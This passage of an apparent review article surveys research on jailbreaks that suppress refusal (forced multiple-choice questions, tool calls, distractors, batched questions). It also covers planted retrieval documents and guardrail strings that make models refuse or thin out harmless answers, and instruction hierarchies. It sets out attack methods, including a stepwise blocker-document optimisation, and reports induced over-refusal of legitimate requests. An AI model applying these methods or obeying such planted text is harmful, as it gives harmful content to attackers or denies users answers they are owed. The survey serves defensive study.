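| Pick an option and explain why | 53.4% | 51.7% |
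| The same, with a specific procedure | 33.4% | 47.6% |
| The same, with a better method if there is one | 31.6% | 44.1% |

Showing the options made little difference. The attack's success rate rose when the prompt called the task a multiple-choice question, rose again when it told the model to pick an option, and peaked at just over 50% when the model also had to give reasons.

Some of the last increase may come from the scoring. GPT-4o graded the responses and was instructed to count a response as severe if it gave logical reasons for a harmful option. A model that had earlier answered with a bare letter would have scored as safe, even if it chose the same option. But human annotators who looked for concrete instructions, or information that makes the harm much easier, agreed with GPT-4o on 92.7% of a sample of 300 responses, so GPT-4o's looser criterion may have mattered little.

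Chen and colleagues also tried removing the request for reasons. GPT-4o's ordinary success rate in Chinese fell only from 31.0% to 30.0%. This is hard to interpret, because a bare letter isn't supposed to count as a success. Either GPT-4o explained its choices anyway or the judge counted bare letters as successes.

The rates decline in the last two rows even though those prompts ask for more. A plausible explanation is that asking for a procedure makes the prompt look like an ordinary harmful request again, which models have learned to refuse. Chen and colleagues can't confirm this, because their formats change both the constraint and the amount of detail. The decline is also far from universal. When the prompt added a procedure, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 70.3% to 6.0% in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed above 90% in English.

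### Differences between models

The models varied widely around the average of about 50%. When they had to pick and explain in English, the severe success rate was 3.3% for GPT-5, 4.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, 32.0% for GPT-4o, 62.0% for Qwen3-Max and 94.3% for Qwen3-8B with reasoning. Mistral-7B gave severe answers to 42.3% of the open questions, so its failures have less to do with the format. Without that model, the English average for open questions would be 2.3%.

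Writing out its reasoning did not clearly protect Qwen3-8B. In the pick-and-explain format, the severe success rate against it was 81.7% with reasoning and 84.0% without in Chinese, and 94.3% with reasoning and 86.7% without in English. Language mattered for some models. The highest ordinary success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 was 72.3% in Chinese and 96.7% in English, but the overall average difference between the languages was under one percentage point.

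The attack needs no technical skill. On Llama-3.1-8B, the pick-and-explain format succeeded on 70.0% of the English questions, compared with 37.7% for a well-known role-play prompt and 25.7% for strings of text that a program had optimised to defeat refusals. Chen and colleagues ran each attack only once per question, which puts methods designed for repeated attempts at a disadvantage.

### Questions written by other models

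GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which look safe in these results, did much worse on questions that other models had written. Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 each write 300 multiple-choice questions in Chinese. The table shows ordinary success rates in the pick-and-explain format.

| Model under test | People's questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash's | Qwen3-Max's | GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
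| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 10.0% | 49.3% | 82.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.7% | 56.3% | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 85.3% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.3% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |

The decline in the more demanding formats also mostly disappeared. On its own questions, GPT-5 still had a success rate of 80.3% in the last format.

GPT-5's questions may differ from the human-written ones in more than quality. Without options, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 5.3% of GPT-5's questions. Adding the options raised this to 91.3%, before the prompt asked for a choice. On the human-written questions, the same step raised the rate from 0% to 1.0%. The options that GPT-5 wrote therefore had a large effect by themselves. They may describe the harm more subtly or be less harmful. Chen and colleagues didn't apply their stricter measure to GPT-5's questions, so the results don't show how dangerous the answers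 were.

The results still weaken any claim that a model is safe because it passed a test written by people. An attacker could also have a model write the options.

### Where the harmful content comes from

In a forced choice, the attacker supplies most of the harmful ideas. When Chen and colleagues removed the options but still asked GPT-4o to answer and explain, the attack's success rate fell from 31.0% to 8.7%. When they also tested the harmful questions with harmless options, the severe success rate fell from 26.7–71.0% to at most 2.0% across four models and both languages.

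The models still usually picked one of the harmless options instead of refusing the harmful question. The format thus seems to discourage refusal whatever the options are, and the options determine whether the answer does harm. The attacker gets a ranking of ideas they already have, plus the model's reasons. This could be useful to someone who can't tell a workable plan from a bad one, but it is less than a full answer to an open question.

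The models compared the options. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the options and asked again, GPT-4o chose the same one in 66.7% of the cases where it complied both times, while random guessing would have done so in 25%.

### Giving the model a way to decline

If a forced choice works by excluding refusal, adding a fifth option that declines to answer should weaken the attack. In the English pick-and-explain format, adding this option lowered the ordinary success rate from 34.3% to 1.3% for GPT-4o, from 66.0% to 1.0% for Qwen3-Max and from 96.7% to 6.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 started below 5% and fell below 1%.

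Llama-3.1-8B hardly improved, going from 70.0% to 64.7%. It chose the new option only 2.0% of the time and refused in its own words 33.3% of the time, so the lack of a permitted refusal can't be the main problem for this model.

A company that builds a form or a moderation tool can include "unsafe" or "send to a human" among the permitted answers, and probably should anyway, since some harmless questions don't fit any of the other answers either. But a user attacking a chat model writes the whole question and will leave such an option out.

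A developer can respond to such an attack with a standing instruction. Chen and colleagues kept the question the same but added a system prompt that told GPT-4o to put safety and ethics first. This also lowered the attack's success rate from 34.3% to 1.3%. They reported this result only for GPT-4o and didn't check whether the instruction made it refuse harmless questions.

### How a letter displaces a refusal

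Chen and colleagues looked only at what the models wrote. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026). They used an existing benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has one correct option and is meant to measure what a model knows rather than to get round a refusal.

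Llama and Qwen each received every question once as multiple choice, with an instruction to reply with a single letter, and several times as an open question. Llama refused in about 10% of its open answers and Qwen in about 1%. In the multiple-choice form, both models almost never refused, even on questions they had refused in the open form, and they answered those questions correctly about as often as the others. A high score on a multiple-choice benchmark therefore shows that a model has the knowledge, but not whether it would refuse to share it.

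To see when each model settles on an answer, Epifantsev and colleagues used a tuned lens, which estimates the model's next-token probabilities from its internal state partway through the computation:

p_ℓ(y) = softmax( W · norm( A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ ) )_y

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and A_ℓ and b_ℓ are a correction learned for that layer to make h_ℓ resemble the final layer's residual stream. Then norm rescales the result, W converts it into logits, and p_ℓ(y) is the estimated probability of token y. The token used as a sign of refusal in Llama was "I", which opened 99.5% of its refusals and only 1.7% of its other answers.

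On the multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama, which has 32 layers, and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The probability of the refusal token stayed near zero throughout. On open questions that the models tended to refuse, the refusal token's probability rose slowly, from about layer 11 to layer 25 in Llama and from 16 to 35 in Qwen. Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that choosing a letter quickly prevents a refusal from building up more slowly.

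The study also measured how closely the model's internal state pointed along the refusal direction. For questions that Llama mostly refused in open-ended form, the cosine similarity at layer 11 was 0.11 to 0.12 without answer options and 0.035 to 0.038 with them, about a third as large. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and a set of clearly harmful ones about 0.34, so the multiple-choice format brought the hazardous questions close to the harmless level.

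This result doesn't quite fit the idea of a race between the letter and the refusal. Layer 11 comes before the layers in which the letter emerges, and later layers can't affect earlier ones while Llama processes a prompt. Something must have weakened the refusal signal before the letter emerged. The weak signal could cause the letter to emerge early, or the same instruction could cause both.

### Removing the heads that choose the letter

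Epifantsev and colleagues then tested whether choosing a letter suppresses refusal. They ranked Llama's attention heads by how much each one raises the logits of A, B, C and D, and switched off the top ten. On questions that Llama mostly refused when they were open-ended, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal token rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect.

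This is causal evidence, but the effect is small, and part of it may arise simply because lowering the logits of the letters leaves more probability for every other token, including the one that opens a refusal. A stronger test would check whether the refusal token gained more probability than other non-letter tokens.

The evidence from Qwen3-8B is weaker. The model's similarity to the refusal direction was close to zero in both formats. The formats ranked in the same order as in Llama, but this result comes from only 67 refused questions. Switching off the model's letter heads did not restore refusal.

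In both models, the instruction to reply with only a letter triggered the effect. Epifantsev and colleagues tested it separately from the sentence that describes the task as multiple choice. With the options alone, or with the description added, the refusal token in Llama had a probability of roughly 0.34 to 0.52. The letter-only instruction cut it to about 0.05. Three wordings of the instruction had the same effect, and placing it in the system prompt or the user's message made no difference. An attacker who can only type into a chat window can therefore use it as effectively as a developer can, and a developer can trigger the effect by accident.

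This also fits the small effect that Chen and colleagues found when they showed the options without asking for a choice. But their later formats don't strictly limit the answer to a letter, so the letter-only instruction can't fully explain their results.

### Tool calls

An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for software to do something, such as send an email or change a file. Their fixed layout leaves little room for an apology. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight open models refused the same harmful tasks less often when using tools than in ordinary conversation. The drop in refusal rate ranged from 15.5 percentage points for Gemma 4 12B (93.5% to 78.0%) to 84.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B (94.1% to 9.6%).

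The researchers introduced tool use in steps to find out what caused the drop in refusal. Telling a model that it was an agent had no consistent effect. Showing it the tools but telling it to reply in ordinary language lowered refusal by 6.4 to 38.9 points. Telling it to make the tool call lowered refusal further in every model.

In the middle step, the model could still refuse in plain words, so the restricted layout can't explain that part of the drop. Something about having tools available must make refusal less likely, even when the model doesn't have to use them.

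Rodríguez and colleagues could tell harmful tasks from harmless ones using the models' internal states, both in conversation and with tools. But at the same measured level of harmfulness, a model was less likely to refuse with tools than in conversation, as if its threshold for refusing were higher. An automated attack also needed fewer steps to defeat refusals with tools.

The size of the drop in refusals is less certain than its direction because refusals were measured differently in the two settings. In conversation, another model judged whether the response was a refusal. With tools, Rodríguez and colleagues looked for calls to the functions that would carry out the harmful task. If they counted every response without such a call as a refusal, including failed attempts at the task, the true drop would be larger than the one they report.

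### Distraction by unrelated tasks

Unlike a forced choice, distractors leave the model free to refuse. If someone asks for a cookie recipe, a poem and something harmful, the model can write the recipe and the poem and refuse the rest. If it answers the harmful part too, either it failed to detect the harm or detecting it didn't lead to a refusal. Adding an explicit option to refuse should therefore help much less against distractors than against a forced choice.

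By this test, the models that stopped refusing when merely shown a set of tools were closer to being distracted than constrained. The same may be true of Llama-3.1-8B, which ignored the refusal option that Chen and colleagues added. A single prompt can also both restrict the answer and draw the model's processing away from the harm.

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested distractors by placing a harmful question inside one of three unrelated requests, which included an essay about flowers and a recipe for cookies. The attack succeeded on 44% of harmful questions with GPT-4 and 47% with Claude v1.3, compared with 3% and 0% when the questions were asked on their own. They counted a response as a refusal if it did the harmless tasks but declined the harmful one.

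In another version, the prompt took back the distractor at the end, and success was only 19% and 0%. The difference could come from the withdrawal, which would suggest that a distractor works mainly when the model has to carry it out. It could also come from the number of tasks or the position of the harmful question, because this version had a single distractor, a couplet about ducks, and the question stood on its own between the distractor and its withdrawal. Taking back the essay and the recipe in the original prompt, and leaving everything else the same, would test the effect of the withdrawal alone.

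Wei and colleagues attribute the effect to mismatched generalization, on the view that safety training had not covered prompts with many unrelated requests.

Rowney and Ying (2026) found lower success rates in a smaller study of two reasoning models, *Distractor-Based Jailbreaking Attacks in Language Models*. They built about 5,000 prompts that surrounded a harmful instruction with unrelated remarks, and got specific harmful answers in 7.5% of attempts with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 13.4% with Ministral 8B. They don't report how often the models answered the harmful instructions alone, so the distractors' contribution is unclear. Their prompts also included fictional settings and invitations to treat the request as an abstract exercise, which can weaken refusal without distracting the model.

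When the attack succeeded, the DeepSeek model used the word "ethical" in its written reasoning about three times per response, compared with 0.09 times for harmless requests. It apparently reasoned about the ethics of the request and answered anyway. A monitor that reads the reasoning might catch such cases, although Rowney and Ying did not test one.

### Neutral instructions and the refusal signal

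*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, a study presented at ICML in 2026, found that adding neutral instructions made models of several types and sizes less likely to refuse harmful requests. The 2023 experiments left open the possibility that style bans work because extra rules lower refusal, even when a refusal wouldn't break them. This finding supports that explanation.

The study also found signs that neutral instructions change the directions associated with refusal in the internal state of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. With the instructions present, adding a direction calculated from prompts without extra instructions was not enough to make the model refuse, but adding directions related to the instructions restored refusal.

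This matters for any defence that monitors or strengthens a fixed refusal direction. Developers might calculate the direction from plain requests, confirm that it works on them, and later find that it fails when a user adds a few harmless instructions. The detailed results come from one small model, so larger models may behave differently.

### One harmful question in a batch

The strongest recent evidence on distraction comes from batch prompting, in which a user puts several questions into one prompt to save money. In *Safety in Batches?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) placed one harmful question among harmless ones and tested six models. On a set of 100 harmful questions, the average success rate rose from under 1% to 62.2%. On another set of 313, it rose to 66.6%.

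The attack also worked on models from leading companies, succeeding on 52% of questions in the smaller set with GPT-5.3 Chat, 53% with Gemini 3 Flash and 66% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kim and colleagues tried seven other attacks on the same models, most of which almost never worked on the GPT and Claude models. They did not test Anthropic's later models, on which fixed attack templates rarely succeeded in 2026.

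Prompt length doesn't explain the result. On Llama-3.1-8B, batches averaging 906 tokens succeeded on 55% of questions, while an attack that used long related passages, averaging 6,654 tokens, succeeded on 40%. Adding more questions to a batch soon stopped raising the success rate.

Kim and colleagues traced the failure inside the open models and describe it as dilution. A probe could still detect the harmful question where it appeared, but the signal faded by the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. The internal state there also moved away from the refusal direction as the batch grew.

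Unrelated maths problems diluted the signal more than questions close to the harmful topic did. With bans on words, related text interfered more than unrelated text. This may be because related text makes a forbidden word more likely, whereas a refusal depends on how harmful the whole prompt appears, and maths problems make it appear less harmful.

Training may also reward the wrong response to a batch. Kim and colleagues used four reward models, which score answers as safety training does, to compare refusing everything, refusing only the harmful question, and answering everything. As they added harmless questions, the advantage of both kinds of refusal shrank, and answering everything eventually scored higher than refusing everything. This makes sense if the scores combine safety with helpfulness, because refusing a whole batch leaves many harmless questions unanswered. These were public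 reward models, and companies may use better ones.

### Training refusal to survive a change of format

Forced choices and batches change the form of a request without hiding its content, so developers can include those forms in safety training. Kim and colleagues report that preference training on batches effectively removed the weakness they found.

Chen and colleagues ran a small trial with Llama-3.1-8B, the model that had ignored the refusal option. They first trained it only to refuse harmful multiple-choice questions, but it started refusing harmless ones too, apparently because it had learned to refuse the format. They then trained it on 210 harmful questions with refusals and 210 harmless questions in the same format. On 60 new harmful questions, the attack success rate fell from 65.0% to zero. The model refused none of 60 new harmless questions, and its accuracy on them rose from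 86.7% to 93.3%. With only 60 harmful test questions, the true attack success rate could still be around 5%. The trial also used the same format for training and testing.

*Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) applies the same idea to many formats at once. Its training data puts each request into several "wrappers", using the same kinds for harmful and harmless requests so that the model can't tell from the wrapper whether to refuse. The set contains 1,750 wrapped harmful examples, 3,500 wrapped harmless ones and 500 harmful requests in their original form. On the wrapped examples, the model learns to restate the underlying request plainly before it responds. This could help against both kinds of attack, because the plain version has no options to choose from and no unrelated tasks around it.

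## Prohibitions that shorten or block ordinary answers

Some attackers may only want a model to answer other people's harmless questions badly, or not at all, rather than to produce harmful content. A seller could gain if AI assistants gave thin answers about a rival's product, and someone with a bad record could gain if assistants refused to discuss it. A trivial ban can produce a thin answer. To get no answer, the attacker does the reverse of refusal suppression and makes the model decline a request it should accept.

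### How much a trivial ban costs

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues wrote 40 questions that deserve long answers, such as how vaccines work and how to start a small business, and added a short ban to each. Six of their eight bans prohibited only commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", or linking words such as "however". Of the other two, one prohibited commas and colons, and the other prohibited commas and lists. GPT-4o compared each restricted answer with an unrestricted one and rated both from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness.

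The table shows the average change in that rating. The last column gives the change for the base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Instruction-tuned | Base version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −17.4% | −11% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −25.9% | −8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −31.0% | not tested |
| Llama-3.3 70B | −34.7% | not tested |
| OLMo-3 7B | −37.7% | not tested |
| Qwen3 30B | −37.9% | not tested |
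| Qwen-2.5 7B | −48.1% | +7% |

The 14% at the low end of the study's published range comes from another judge, GPT-4o-mini, which measured a smaller loss in Mistral. The 70-billion-parameter Llama lost more than the 8-billion-parameter one, so larger models aren't obviously better protected. But the larger Llama is also a later version and may differ in training.

Ten people with scientific or technical training rated 960 pairs of answers without knowing which answer was restricted. They rated the restricted answers as less comprehensive by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama 8B and 47% for Qwen-2.5, close to GPT-4o's figures. Ratings of the information in the answers fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as ratings of verbosity and readability, so the evaluators were responding to more than clumsy prose.

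For eight of the questions, GPT-4o also listed the factual claims in the unrestricted answer and checked which ones appeared in the restricted answer. On average, 49.8% did. This comparison probably overstates the loss, because two unrestricted answers to the same question would also make somewhat different claims, and the analysis did not compare such pairs. Under the ban on lists, for example, answers kept 89% of their length but only 58% of the claims, and some of that gap may be ordinary variation.

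Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues blame instruction tuning, since the base models showed only small and inconsistent effects. But a base model hasn't learned to follow instructions and may not have followed the bans. The researchers report compliance rates only for two instruction-tuned models. The base models' scores also had less room to fall, because their unrestricted answers scored about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 or 9 for the tuned versions.

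### A failure of planning

The researchers describe this constraint-induced response collapse as a planning failure. They think the model could write a full answer while obeying the rule, but plans a short one before it starts writing. Their main evidence is a two-pass test, in which the model first answers freely and then rewrites its answer to obey the ban. Qwen-2.5 wrote 402 words about vaccines without a ban and 55 words when it had to avoid "the". When it rewrote the long answer without "the", the new version had 323 words and kept the original seven steps.

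Across ten questions and two bans, Llama 8B's answers were 49% of their usual length when written in one pass and 96% when written in two. Mistral's rose from 52% to 91%, and Qwen-2.5's from 13% to 59%. Under the comma ban, Qwen's answers reached only 40% of their usual length even with two passes, so it may have difficulty writing without commas regardless of how it plans.

The rewriting prompt also included an instruction to stay comprehensive, which the one-pass prompt lacked. A fairer test would include that instruction in both. If the instruction alone restored the answers' length, developers could use it instead of generating every answer twice.

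The second piece of evidence comes from probes that predict the length of an answer from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before it writes anything. The measure of success is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the actual length, ŷ the predicted length and ȳ the average length. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The probes scored between 0.51 and 0.94 on five instruction-tuned models and below zero on two base models.

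A third of the prompts had no ban and the rest had one, so a probe could score high just by detecting the ban. For example, if unrestricted answers averaged 400 words and restricted ones 50, with a standard deviation of 50 in each group, such a probe would score 0.92. The probes also scored highest on the models whose answers shrank most, as one would expect if the probes were mainly detecting the ban. The results show that the information needed to predict a short answer is present early, but not that the model has made a plan.

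Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning ties good answers to a few templates, and that banning a common token makes those templates unusable. Two of their results fit this explanation poorly. Llama 8B lost 26% and Qwen-2.5 lost 42% under the ban on semicolons, which a writer can easily do without. They lost only 17% and 18% under the ban on lists, which rules out the usual template altogether.

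The wording may explain the difference, since the list ban also told the model to write flowing paragraphs instead. Adding it to the comma ban reduced Qwen-2.5's loss from 71% to 51%, even though the model then had more rules to follow. Perhaps a bare prohibition makes a model cautious in general, while a positive instruction tells it what to produce. The experiment didn't test the ban on lists and the request for paragraphs separately.

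A rule against opening remarks such as "Certainly!" cut Qwen-2.5's average answer from 448 words to 113 and reduced comprehensiveness by 40% for Qwen and 18% for Llama 8B. Qi and colleagues found that refusals depend on their first few words in a similar way. Other rules that a company might impose also made answers less comprehensive. Requiring a professional tone reduced comprehensiveness by 13% for Llama and 20% for Qwen, and requiring cautious legal phrasing reduced it by 26% for Llama and 27% for Qwen.

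### Why the damage is easy to miss

GPT-4o-mini rated Llama 8B's answers only 3.5% lower under the bans when it scored each answer alone, but 23.4% lower when it saw the restricted and unrestricted answers together. For the ban on lists, it found no loss when scoring answers alone. A judge that sees only a short answer may not notice what is missing, because the answer can still be accurate and well written.

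The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the single-answer score averages four qualities, including clarity, while the paired figure covers only comprehensiveness. Seeing two answers side by side may also exaggerate the contrast. But chatbot users normally see only one answer, as the judge did in single scoring, so they may not notice the damage either.

Formatting rules can also make answers less accurate. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) added 15 kinds of formatting instruction, most of them not bans, to standard test questions. Across the three models, accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and by 3 to 11 points on single maths problems, but hardly changed on trivia. Mittal also reports a fall from 93% to 27% for OpenAI's o4-mini, but this compares one maths problem without a formatting rule to three at once with a rule, so it doesn't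 isolate the rule's effect. The same model scored 54% on five problems at once, which suggests that the scoring was unreliable when a prompt contained several problems.

The models in that study almost always obeyed bans on words and commas, even while solving another problem. They followed instructions about how to end an answer much less often. A ban is therefore a fairly dependable way for an attacker to shorten answers, provided the model accepts it.

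### Planting a ban in a document

Neither study tested an attack, so any account of how someone might exploit the effect is an inference. The most likely route is a document that the model reads. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds the documents most relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. An attacker could publish a page containing a ban, presented as a house style for anyone who quotes the page. If the model applied the ban to its whole answer, it might also leave out information from other pages.

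Few readers would notice missing semicolons or opening remarks, so banning those would suit this purpose better than banning commas. However, the attack could easily fail. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues put every ban in the user's own request, where the model ought to obey it, but a well-trained model should not obey a ban just because it appears in a retrieved page. Instructions hidden in scientific manuscripts for a similar purpose had mixed results.

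Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, tested an attack that has the same aim but doesn't prohibit anything. They planted a document that describes made-up disagreements between sources, because models have learned to hedge when they are unsure. When a user asks about the origin of the song "Hotel California", the model discusses the song at length without committing to an answer, which the researchers call a soft failure.

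One language model drafts several versions of such a document, and another scores how informative the resulting answers are. The program keeps and revises the versions that lead to vague answers rather than refusals. Against three older models, two Llama-2 models and Mistral 7B, the attack produced vague answers to between 80% and 98% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. Outright failures to answer stayed below 15%. A standard refusal detector found almost no refusals, so a company that monitors only refusals would miss the attack.

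### Blocker documents

An attacker can also aim for an open refusal. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) showed that one planted "blocker" document could stop a retrieval system from answering a particular question. The attacker in their study could query the system and edit the document, but didn't know which language model or search method the system used. They did have to know the question in advance. The main method works by trial and error:

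1. Start the document with the question itself, so that the search ranks it highly, and add 50 exclamation marks.
2. Pick one of the 50 tokens, try 32 random replacements, and put the question to the system each time.
3. Keep the version whose answer is closest in meaning to a chosen refusal.
4. Repeat up to 1,000 times, stopping early if the system declines to answer.

The finished blocker documents prevented six small and medium-sized models from answering 28% to 73% of the questions they had previously answered. A plain instruction to ignore the other documents and decline to answer worked in up to 90% of cases. This is a suppression instruction, since it forbids the model to use the documents that contain the answer.

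Shafran and colleagues also found limits. Blockers built against the smaller models worked on larger ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at most 13% of the time. The optimised text was gibberish, which a filter could easily detect, and rephrasing the user's question cut success to 16% or less. Among three 7-billion-parameter models, the one with the best overall trustworthiness score on a public benchmark was the easiest to block. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but a model that refuses readily gives this kind of attacker more opportunity to trigger a refusal.

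*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) proposes an explanation for why models refuse harmless requests. Harmful training examples usually contain some innocent wording, and safety training can link that wording to refusal. The model may then refuse a harmless request that resembles it. In the models' internal states, the harmless requests they refused were closer to this wording than the ones they answered.

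Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) exploited safety training more directly in *Hoist with His Own Petard*. Their planted text repeats the expected question, then diverts the model to an obviously harmful request. The model refuses that request and leaves the user's question unanswered. The attack stopped GPT-4 from answering 79% of questions on one dataset and about 25% on two others, while Llama-2 7B failed to answer 58% to 97%.

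Newer models mostly ignore such diversions, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, found that a document can also make them refuse without giving any orders. It describes an invented risk that makes a harmless question seem improper to answer, such as a court order protecting the identity of the person the user asks about.

GPT-5.2 writes the document and revises it until a simulated search ranks it highly and a stand-in model, DeepSeek-V3.2, refuses the question. The attacker never has to query the real target. Li and colleagues compared this attack with the earlier ones on 200 questions from one dataset, excluding any that the model failed to answer without an attack. The filter in the last column is a Meta classifier that checks new documents for injected instructions.

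| Planted text | Llama-3 8B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised gibberish (2024) | 63.7% | 21.5% | 5.0% |
| Diversion to a harmful request (2025) | 74.8% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Invented risk (2026) | 61.6% | 76.3% | 73.1% |

On two other datasets, the invented risk stopped GPT-5.2 from answering 68.5% and 94.5% of questions. Documents also transferred between models far better than in 2024. Those developed only against Llama-3 8B stopped GPT-5.2 from answering 83.3% of questions. Li and colleagues attribute this transfer to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that developers train their models to refuse similar things for similar reasons.

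This attack is harder to dismiss as a simple mistake by the model, because caution might be the right response if the court order were real. Training a model to ignore every warning in a document would therefore create a different problem. The right response depends on whether the warning is true, and the attacker has filled the document with dates and other details to make it believable.

Those details seem to matter most for getting the document past a plausibility filter. With the filter in place, removing them cut the attack's success rate from 75.0% to 11.1%, but it also cut the share of documents that passed the filter from 96.3% to 14.8%. Roughly three-quarters of the documents that passed worked, with or without the details.

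None of the six defences that Li and colleagues tried on GPT-5.2 worked well on all three datasets. Rephrasing the question lowered the attack's success rate from 68.5% to 43.8% on one dataset but hardly changed it on the other two. A fake-news classifier lowered it from 76.3% to 53.7% on one of those two. The attacker still has to predict the question and get a document into the collection, which is much easier on a public wiki than in a company's controlled archive.

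### Safeguards that block harmless requests

Many products also use a guardrail, a separate model that checks requests and blocks unsafe ones. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tried to make guardrails block everything. Their attacker adds a short string to the template that an application wraps around each user's request, for example by breaking into the user's software or offering a corrupted template for download. Every request then includes the string.

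Researchers with full access to Llama Guard 3, a guardrail that Meta released in 2024, found strings of about 30 characters that blocked over 97% of harmless requests. They started from a harmful request and repeatedly replaced or deleted tokens, favouring short strings that no longer looked harmful but still triggered the guardrail. The attack worked better on Llama Guard 3 than on the original Llama Guard, blocking 84% of requests compared with 54% when the string appeared at a random place in the request.

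Without access to the guardrail's internals, the attack still blocked 85% of requests when the string came at the end. It blocked at most 16% against GPT-4o's own safety training, and strings developed on Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7% of requests to GPT-4o. Zhang, Xiong and Mao also fine-tuned models on harmless questions paired with refusals. Ten examples made GPT-3.5 refuse 57% of harmless requests but GPT-4o only 2%. Twenty examples that taught the models to refuse after an ordinary-looking trigger sentence raised the refusal rate to 78% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for GPT-4o.

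Two existing defences made the attack on guardrails less effective but left the guardrails nearly useless. Even without an attack, the guardrails then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless ones.

A guardrail can also deny service without blocking anything. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes planted text that makes an AI agent's guardrail reason at great length, slowing it by a factor of up to 148. If the system lets actions through when the guardrail runs out of time, an attacker can use the delay to bypass the safety check.

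## Whose prohibitions a model should obey

A web page may contain a line that forbids a shopping assistant to mention rival products. The line can work only if the assistant's model obeys whoever wrote the page. An instruction hierarchy is meant to prevent this. It ranks the sources of a model's instructions, and when two sources conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea in 2024 and trained a model to apply it.

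### How the ranking works

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the three levels of the original proposal. The system message, which the model's provider writes, takes priority over the user's messages, which take priority over the results of tools such as search engines. If the system message forbids revealing the PIN 1234 and the user asks for it, the model should refuse. OpenAI has since added a level for application developers, between the system message and the user's messages.

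To define the rule for conflicts, Guo and colleagues treat each source's instructions as a set of acceptable replies. The model starts with all possible replies and works down the ranking:

B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if the two sets overlap, and B_(i−1) if they don't

Here C_i is the set of replies that satisfy source i, and B_i is the set that remains after the model has considered that source. Suppose the developer of a recipe app bans the word "butter", and a user asks for a shortbread recipe under 100 words. Some short recipes use margarine without mentioning butter, so the sets overlap and the model can satisfy both people. If the user also insists that the recipe contain the word "butter", no reply satisfies both, and the model follows the developer's ban.

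Taken literally, the formula would then discard the user's whole message, including the request for a recipe. Guo and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they write that the model ignores only the conflicting instructions. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) also trains models to reject the conflicting part of a request and help with the rest.

Other researchers use more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has five, so the model has to learn ten pairwise priorities: the levels are the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, an individual user's settings, the user's message, and data or tool results. Five levels may still be too few for an AI agent, which might read one email from the user's manager and another from a stranger, both as tool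 results. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that existing methods rank messages by type and train models on fewer than five ranks. It is unclear whether those models could handle many more.

### What OpenAI's rules allow

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, turns the ranking into rules about who may restrict a model. The table shows the levels in the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025).

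| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI | Only root rules |
| Developer | The company building the application | OpenAI |
| User | The person using it | OpenAI and the developer |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec | Developers and users, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, the model's own earlier messages | Ignored by default |

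When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one wins.

The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an earlier edition and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". Under a new note, a model should not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task or acting indirectly. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes another added rule, that a preference the model has inferred from context can never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank.

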